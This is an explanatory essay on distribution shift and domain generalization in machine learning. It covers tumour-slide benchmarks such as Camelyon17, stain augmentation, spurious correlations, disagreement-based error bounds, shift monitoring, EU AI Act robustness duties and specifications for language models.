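The generator that MBDG learned from the tumour slides mainly varies their colour and brightness. Robey and colleagues replaced it with standard image changes and kept the rest of MBDG. They tried changing colour, changing brightness and contrast, and three versions of RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard changes. These substitutes gave strong results, but the learned generator gave the best. When the generator altered the images, the MBDG network's predictions also changed much less than those of the ERM and IRM networks.

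These tests do not include ordinary training on recoloured slides, so they do not show how much the constraint adds. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They used stain colour jitter, which expresses a slide's colours in terms of its two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and varies them at random. Ordinary training on the altered slides reached 90.5% at the test hospital. The best of the other methods, which included general-purpose augmentations, DANN, CORAL and IRM, reached 75.3%.

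Robey and colleagues used an ERM score of 73.3% as their baseline. MBDG improves on it by 21.5 points and stain jitter by 17.2. The 4.3-point difference is uncertain because the two teams ran their experiments separately. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists slightly different figures from July 2024, with 93.3% for MBDG and 92.1% for ERM with targeted augmentation.

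Stain jitter also makes a network less sensitive to stain, so its success supports the view that invariance to stain matters. But it also suggests that an explicit constraint adds little once the training images vary in the right way. IRM, which has an explicit penalty but does not vary the stain, did worse than ERM.

Good hyperparameter tuning may achieve much of the same gain. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* lists 90.2% for both ERM and IRM, in tuned results from July 2023. If the tuning used no labels from the test hospital, most of MBDG's reported lead reflects weak baselines. Otherwise, the ERM and IRM scores overstate performance on an unseen domain.

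Augmentation can also work without any knowledge of staining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, use the Fourier transform, which separates an image into waves. The waves' amplitudes carry much of the image's style, and their phases much of its structure. The method mixes the amplitudes of two slides, keeps the phases of one, and then blends in some of the second slide's pixels. This improved accuracy on Camelyon17 by 4.9 points over other general-purpose methods. But the method uses unlabelled slides from the target hospital, so that hospital is not an unseen domain.

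Pretraining has since made all these techniques less important on Camelyon17. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP network, which reached 96.0% at the test hospital with ordinary training and 97.1% with stain jitter. Both scores are higher than MBDG's, which came from a smaller network. A vision transformer pretrained without labels scored 95.4% in Wizwand's 2024 results. The best score listed on Wizwand's *WILDS-CAM* is a balanced accuracy of 98.3%. So few errors remain that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between good methods.

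High accuracy also does not require features that hide the hospital, as the tests of pathology foundation models by Grisi and colleagues showed.

### Why satellite images gained so little

Stain suits MBDG because it differs greatly between hospitals, a generator can change it without altering the cells, and it should not affect the diagnosis. The variation in satellite images meets these conditions less well. The test images in FMoW-WILDS come from later years than the training images, so they may show new kinds of building or a different mix of land uses, which recolouring the training images would not reproduce.

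Some differences between domains are also useful for prediction. The colour of soil and vegetation can indicate the region, which helps predict land use. A model required to make the same prediction after a change of colour could not use that clue. These reasons are plausible, but Robey and colleagues did not test them on FMoW-WILDS.

Gao and colleagues analyse the cost of removing useful clues in a linear model. Each domain has $p$ features whose averages differ between domains. Some of them help to predict the target everywhere, and the others are spurious. The $D$ training domains and the test domains are random draws from one population, and the learner has unlimited data from each training domain. Let $C$ be the extra error from ignoring all $p$ features, compared with the best possible predictor. The expected extra error of each approach is then:

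- *Randomising all $p$ features:* exactly $C$, however many training domains there are.
- *Ordinary training:* at least $C\,(1-D/p)$ when $D<p$.
- *Randomising only the spurious features:* at most of the order of $\log D/D$, once $D$ is large compared with the number of useful features.

The simulations used 5 useful features and 500 spurious ones. With 100 training domains, the lower limit for ordinary training is about $0.80C$. This limit falls slowly as the number of domains grows, whereas the penalty for full invariance is always $C$. Randomising only the spurious features had by far the lowest error when there were few domains. With little data, full invariance also had lower error than ordinary training when there were few domains, but higher error once there were enough.

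Experiments on wildlife photographs and recordings of birdsong are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds, and pasted bird calls into other recordings. In one version, the new background could come from any camera or region. In the other, it came only from a camera that had photographed the same species or, for the birdsong, from the same region, which preserves clues about habitat. The table gives macro F1, a score that counts every species equally.

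| Training data | Wildlife photographs | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Pasted onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Pasted onto a matching background | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Pasting onto any background still produced more than half of the improvement. Choosing suitable backgrounds added the rest, but it requires knowing in advance which parts of the background are useful.

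Camelyon17 has a similar complication. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. Features related to stage therefore differ between hospitals but still help to identify tumours. Stain jitter preserves these features, but a method that makes the hospitals' features look alike may remove them.

Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many algorithms designed to learn invariant features produced features that were invariant across the training domains but not in unseen ones. Error was lower where the features were more invariant in the unseen domains, which supports invariance as a goal. In another common pattern, the features became more invariant in all domains but less informative in the unseen ones, which limited accuracy.

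### Accuracy on the line

Networks that are more accurate in their training domains are usually more accurate in new domains too. On a plot of the two accuracies for many networks, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Gao and colleagues interpret their results on wildlife photographs using such a line, which Miller and colleagues fitted in 2021 to networks of many sizes. A network above the line has effective robustness, meaning that it is more accurate in new domains than its training-domain accuracy predicts.

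General-purpose augmentations moved networks along the line and so raised accuracy in both kinds of domain. Pasting animals onto matching backgrounds moved them above the line. Methods that seek invariance across domains also produced networks above the line, but most of these networks were less accurate in new domains than ordinarily trained ones, so effective robustness alone is not a reason to prefer a method.

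The line poses a problem for theories of spurious features. If networks gain accuracy in training by using features that mislead elsewhere, the most accurate ones should do badly in new domains. This could mean that such features rarely matter in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude instead that most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose a network's reliance on them.

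ColoredMNIST illustrates this kind of shift. A classifier that follows colour on a random share $t$ of images and the digit on the rest has an accuracy of $(75+10t)\%$ on the pooled +90% and +80% training domains. In a test domain where colour agrees with the label with probability $c$, its accuracy is $75\%+t(c-75\%)$. The next table compares three possible test domains.

| Colour agrees with label in test domain | Test accuracy of digit rule | Test accuracy of colour rule | Change in test accuracy per extra point in training |
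|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | +0.5 points |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | −0.5 points |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | −6.5 points |

In the first test domain, colour is less reliable than in training, but classifiers that use it still do better. The results would therefore lie on a rising line, and the benchmark would reward reliance on colour. According to Salaudeen's related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable only if the relation between the non-causal features and the label reverses in the new domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

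Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show accuracy on the line. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The few suitable datasets include some where an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the relation between features and outcomes.

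Stanford HAI describes a set of chest images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network could score well by detecting the tube and then miss patients who had not yet received treatment. A test set from another hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with a collapsed lung also had tubes.

This weakens DomainBed's evidence against invariance methods, which is that ERM did as well as its rivals. A method that removes spurious features cannot show an advantage on benchmarks where those features still help. But the finding does not show that invariance methods would win on better benchmarks, and ERM may be the right choice if most new hospitals resemble those in existing benchmarks. A hospital worried about rare, severe failures has more reason to want a test in which the spurious correlation reverses.

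A rising line is also weak evidence about any single network. If all the networks in a plot use the digit and differ only in how accurately they recognise it, the more accurate ones score higher in every domain, so the points rise even when the test domain is −90%. To be informative, the plot therefore has to include networks that rely on colour to different degrees.

Averaging over the test set can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search the test data for groups of examples on which more accurate networks do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. For example, if each extra point of accuracy in training comes with a fall of 0.5 points on 60% of the test images and a rise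 of 2 points on the other 40%, average test accuracy still rises by 0.5 points.

A search like this could just collect mislabelled images, because a better network disagrees with wrong labels more often. The paper reports that the examples in each group are related in meaning, which random labelling mistakes would not easily explain. Systematic mistakes could still produce such groups, and ruling them out would require checking the labels.

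### Spurious features in text

Stanford HAI reports that the team also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites. Training a language model to be invariant to these correlations would require a way to change the spurious feature without changing the correct label.

MBDG assumes that its transformations leave labels unchanged, which can be difficult to ensure in text. Suppose that comments mentioning a religion are more often abusive in the training data. One could replace the religion's name with another and require the same prediction, but the replacement might turn a harmless remark into an insult. A similar difficulty arises if a reward model, which scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, favours long answers, because shortening an answer may also remove information that the judges wanted.

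### An experiment to separate the explanations

Tissue slides would suit such an experiment, because a laboratory can scan the same slide on two machines. In the training set, most tumour slides would come from one scanner and most healthy slides from the other. The laboratory would build three test sets, in which the relation between scanner and diagnosis is respectively the same as in training, absent, and reversed.

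It would train networks in five ways, with the same amount of tuning for each and no use of the test sets:

1. ERM on the original images.
2. ERM with labelled copies in altered stain colours.
3. A constraint that predictions stay the same when the stain colour changes, without labelled copies.
4. Both labelled copies and the constraint.
5. A constraint that predictions stay the same when the slide is upside down.

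The last condition is a control. Slides have no natural orientation, so turning one does not affect the diagnosis, and orientation should not differ between scanners. A constraint on orientation can make a network simpler or more stable, but it cannot stop the network from relying on the scanner's colours.

| Explanation of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better tuning | Well-tuned ERM matches the other methods |
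| A simpler or more stable network | The orientation constraint helps as much as the stain constraint |
| More varied training images | Labelled copies alone do as well as any method with the stain constraint |
| The explicit stain constraint | It beats labelled copies, most clearly when the scanner's relation to the diagnosis reverses |

Repeating the experiment with a pretrained network would show whether the constraint still matters once the network starts with good features. Adding the learned generator as a condition would show whether it outperforms stain jitter.

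The laboratory would also need many runs. If ERM varied as much as it did on Camelyon17, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of 3.1 points, which is large compared with the 4.3-point gap between MBDG and stain jitter. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 100 runs.

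## Whether the shift can be specified and checked in advance

The experiment with two scanners would show whether a stain constraint works when the scanner changes. The laboratory would still have to know that the next hospital will differ in its scanner or staining, and not in something that the constraint ignores. Certificates and learned models of shift both depend on such knowledge, which involves three questions:

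1. Can anyone write down the set of shifts that might occur?
2. Do the data at the new hospital stay inside that set?
3. If they leave it, will anyone notice?

A shift can be easy to specify but hard to check in advance. "Any rotation of up to 30 degrees" is easy to write down, but a new scanner that changes the colours falls outside it. Hospital staff might notice an odd colour at once, but miss that the hospital sees more early tumours than the specification allows.

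Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that users can rarely tell how badly real data violate a precise model of shift, and so usually cannot trust a bound that depends on such a model. Rosenfeld and Garg prefer to wait for unlabelled data from the new domain.

### How well specifications match reality

| Specification | What the user supplies | What it leaves out | How to check a new image |
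|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation angle | A formula and a largest angle | Every change except rotation | Measure the angle |
| Distance ball around each image | A distance and a radius | Large changes, including harmless ones | Compare it with the original image |
| Learned generative model | Examples of the change and a radius | Changes that the generator cannot produce | Look for a setting of the generator that turns the original into the new image |

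An angle exactly specifies how a slide has been rotated, which is useful when a technician may insert slides at any angle, but few differences between hospitals are that simple to specify.

A distance ball can exclude realistic shifts while including unrealistic ones. If every pixel may change by up to 10% of the brightness scale, the ball excludes a uniform brightening of 15%, which would not trouble a pathologist, but includes many noise patterns that no scanner produces. A certificate has to cover all of these patterns. Wu and colleagues consider such balls useful against malicious attacks, but point out that simple equations often cannot describe changes in the weather.

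Wu and colleagues' learned generator comes closer to real changes. They cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that a sufficiently well-trained generator can approximate nearly every real alteration. For an original image and its altered version, some setting $z$ of size at most $\alpha$ produces an image within $\beta$ of the altered one. A certificate therefore has to extend to the radius $\alpha$, and even then it covers the generated image and not the real one, which may differ by $\beta$. The radii that Wu and colleagues could verify were small compared with the generator's full range, so their certificates would probably fall short of $\alpha$.

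Wu and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice and that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They describe a mismatch between specification and reality as common in formal verification and often unavoidable. They propose that people review both the shifts the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds. The classifier needs more work if a counterexample looks realistic; otherwise the generator does. They compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams keep adjusting specifications together with product teams.

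Human review is better at finding unrealistic images than missing ones. A generator that returned every image unchanged would yield a certificate for every correctly classified image and leave no counterexample to review. Slides scanned on two machines would expose this fault. For each slide, the laboratory could search for a $z$ within the certified radius that turns one scan into the other, and count how often none exists. Wu and colleagues warn that collecting data on new shifts may be expensive, but think the cost may be justified where safety is critical. The test also covers only machines that the laboratory can already use.

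### Bounds from disagreement between classifiers

Once the new hospital has sent unlabelled slides, the laboratory can look for a plausible way its classifier might be wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. If thorough training fails to produce a critic that does both, the target error is probably low.

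Let $h$ be the classifier and $h'$ the critic. The disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(h,h')$ is the share of target images on which they disagree minus the share of source images on which they disagree. If $y^*$ is the correct labelling rule, then by definition

$$\operatorname{err}_T(h)=\operatorname{err}_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*).$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target data. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic is at least as bad a case, so that $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$. With $n_S$ source images and $n_T$ target images, this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

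$$\operatorname{err}_T(h)\ \le\ \widehat{\operatorname{err}}_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}} ,$$

where the hats denote values measured on the samples. Suppose the classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 20% of target images. The first two terms add up to 22%. With 5,000 images from each domain and 99% confidence, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the bound is about 27%. With only 68 target images, the smallest number in their experiments, the last term alone is at least 18 points.

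The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the network's features or its class scores. Class scores contain less information, which limits the critic and usually makes the bound lower. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) modifies the method because the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on images that could have come from either domain. It trains another network to recognise the domain, and gives less weight to disagreement on target images that look like source images. It also assumes that, where the domains overlap, the classifier does no worse on the target than on the source.

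Mishra and Liu compared the methods on a wide range of image benchmarks, requesting 99% confidence for the bounds. The average gap in the table is the average difference between predicted and true accuracy for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods such as DANN. ATC, an earlier method, estimates accuracy from the network's confidence and does not try to bound it.

| Method | Average gap | True error within the prediction, other networks | True error within the prediction, domain-adversarial networks |
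|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 28.6% of cases | 20.0% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 28.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, class scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Mishra and Liu, class scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 73.3% |

ATC's estimates are closest on average, but most are too optimistic. Mishra and Liu's method gives tighter bounds than Rosenfeld and Garg's, but its bounds fail more often.

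Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures for domain-adversarial networks. A critic with a large discrepancy would disagree with the classifier mostly on target images, so its disagreements would help to tell the domains apart. Domain-adversarial training removes the features such a critic needs, so the bound falls even if the classifier still makes mistakes.

The assumption about the critic is also hard to check. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The evidence for it is that the bound held on past benchmarks, where labels were available, but a new hospital may be unlike any of them.

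Even when a sufficiently bad critic exists, training may not find it. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of disagreements, so these methods minimise a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes this can select the wrong critic, however much data is used. With ten classes, the critic should disagree with the classifier on images that are between about 56% and 100% as common in the source domain as in the target, but the loss is lower when it agrees. The bound can therefore be too low.

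Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss without this fault, and it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, when the requested confidence was high, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than that confidence level allowed.

Marchant and colleagues also found that the new loss improved an alarm for harmful covariate shift in tests on heart patients' records. They measured the alarm by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a shifted sample receives a higher alarm score than an unshifted one. The new loss raised this area from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten unlabelled patients, but with 50 patients the area was close to 1 for both losses.

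### Testable learning

A learner can also decline to output a classifier when the target data differ too much from the training data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a model in which the learner runs a test on labelled training data and unlabelled target data. If the test accepts, the learner outputs a classifier with guaranteed low error on the target, but if it rejects, there is no guarantee. The test must accept with high probability when the inputs in the two domains have the same distribution. Otherwise, a test that always rejected would satisfy the definition.

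In the earlier example of irregularity scores, every cut-off between 4 and 6 fits the training data, and these cut-offs disagree only about cells that score in that range. One test draws 299 random cells from the new hospital and accepts if none of them scores in that range. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of the hospital's cells then lie in the range, so every cut-off that fits the training data has an error of at most 1% there. The error bound assumes that one cut-off in the range is correct at both hospitals.

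Such a test is hard to run efficiently when the rules have many inputs. A follow-up paper, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), explains that bounds based on a distance between domains do not give guarantees for efficient algorithms without strong assumptions about the target. Testable learning avoids computing such a distance. The paper's rules, intersections of halfspaces, combine several linear cut-offs and are far simpler than the networks that analyse slides.

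Disagreement bounds and testable learning need a sample from the new hospital, so they can be applied only after the shift has occurred, when the hospital is no longer an unseen domain. The hospital can still run them before it uses the classifier on patients, which may be early enough for a planned installation. They do not protect against a change between two checks, and a manufacturer cannot use them to determine in advance which hospitals its product will suit.

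### When the inputs stay the same

Concept shift is the hardest case because it can leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose a hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria, and its pathologists now label 5% of slides differently. The distribution of slides stays the same, so any alarm that uses only unlabelled slides goes off exactly as often as it would have without the change, no matter how many slides it uses or how good its algorithm is.

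A test for testable learning has to accept these slides because their distribution has not changed, so its guarantee must rest on an assumption that links the labels in the two domains. Mishra and Liu start from a bound with the same label-dependent term as Ben-David and colleagues' bound. They then assume, as Rosenfeld and Garg do, that both domains share one labelling rule, which makes the term zero.

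ColoredMNIST shows that a partial change in the inputs may not be enough either. The colour rule has an error of 15% on the pooled training data and 90% in the test domain. Colour and digit indicate different labels on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so a critic that follows the digit has a discrepancy of 37.5 points. No critic can have a larger discrepancy, because 37.5 points is also the total variation distance between the two sets of images. Adding this to the training error gives a bound of at most 52.5%, apart from the term for sampling error, although the true error is 90%.

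In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between these kinds of shift for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough. Their system sorted users' requests by intent and aimed for 90% of its answers to be correct (90% precision). When they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new frequencies raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

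One experiment simulated concept shift by turning some confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting could not help, because the requests contained no information about the change. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the system could no longer certify any threshold and stopped answering.

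A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. This is roughly what we should expect, since labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 labels, and a 2.5% shift adds only two or three errors to them. A single test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 540 labels to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 7.5% from one of 5%. With 5% of requests labelled, collecting that many labels would take nearly 11,000 requests.

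New certificates also need labels. Priye and colleagues calculate that 179 answered examples give an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate when the target precision is 90% and the true error is 5%. Certifying 50 groups separately takes 450 examples per group. If the true error is 9%, that number rises to 13,407 because the error is so close to the permitted 10%.

Monitoring works much better for shifts that change what the model predicts. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared the frequencies of predicted labels in windows of 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. This test detected 95–99% of label shifts that monitors of confidence and input features had missed.

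### What European law asks developers to declare

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment. Developers must state the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness.

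This last duty comes closest to a shift specification but is much looser than one. A developer could warn that unfamiliar staining may reduce accuracy without stating how unfamiliar the staining can be or how far accuracy may fall. Neither article requires a certificate covering a defined set of shifts or sets a numerical threshold for robustness.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in its Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to a summary by a third law firm, VdA, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.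 A tumour classifier built into a medical device would probably belong to the second group.

### Specifications for language models

A specification for a language model has to define both the possible inputs and what counts as a wrong answer. Wrong answers are easy to define if the model chooses from a fixed list of options, and some changes to the input are then easy to list. For example, four options can be arranged in 24 orders, so a developer can try them all and prove that the model's answer to that question does not depend on the order.

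Saeed and colleagues studied small language models that make such choices. Adding a wrong option that closely resembled another option reduced the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 73.3% to 59.3%, but that of a 4-billion-parameter model only from 91.1% to 89.7%. The larger model's accuracy fell further on new subject matter, to 55.4% on banking requests with 77 possible intents.

Saeed and colleagues also certified rules for when the models should abstain, with a target error of 10% among the answered questions. The certificate assumes that calibration and test data come from the same distribution, and they state that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts". They ran 27 tests on shifted data for each model. With a certified threshold on a learned confidence score, the error exceeded the target in five tests for the smaller model and three for the larger one. When they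 removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, their full method made the larger model abstain on 72%, 14% and 38% of questions in three training runs.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of possible answers. Two differently worded answers may both be right, so counting disagreements between two models does not measure error. Mishra and Liu leave defining disagreement and overlap for large language models to future work. The inputs are also hard to define, because no one can list or sample from every request a user might make, and small edits to a request can change the correct answer.

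Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses which software function to call. A single gate for all calls could certify 70% precision while letting every call through, but to certify 90% it could let through only 17%. They studied only single calls, not longer tasks. In a longer task, each action affects the inputs to the next, so a software agent can move itself outside the distribution on which its calls were certified. Usable specifications exist for narrow parts of a language model's work, such as reordered options, but none of these methods provides one for open-ended use.

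### A trial at hospitals that join later

A group of hospitals could find out whether the shift in its own slides can be specified and checked in advance. Before any new hospital joined, the laboratory would publish its shift specification, the accuracy it had certified and a rule for raising an alarm from unlabelled slides. Pathologists would then label a random sample of slides at every new hospital, whether or not the alarm went off.

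| Result at a new hospital | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The images fit the specification, but accuracy is below the certified level | An assumption is false, most likely the one about labels |
| The images do not fit, accuracy is low and the alarm goes off | The specification is too narrow, but monitoring works |
| Accuracy is low and the alarm does not go off | Unlabelled data are not enough to protect this hospital |
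| The images do not fit, but accuracy is still high | The specification is narrower than it needs to be |

To judge whether the images fit, the laboratory would also scan some of each hospital's glass slides on its own machine and use those scans as the originals for comparison. If 59 hospitals are sampled at random and none has low accuracy without an alarm, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of such hospitals would. The statement would apply to the period of the trial. Diagnostic criteria can change later without visibly changing the slides, so pathologists would have to keep labelling some of them.
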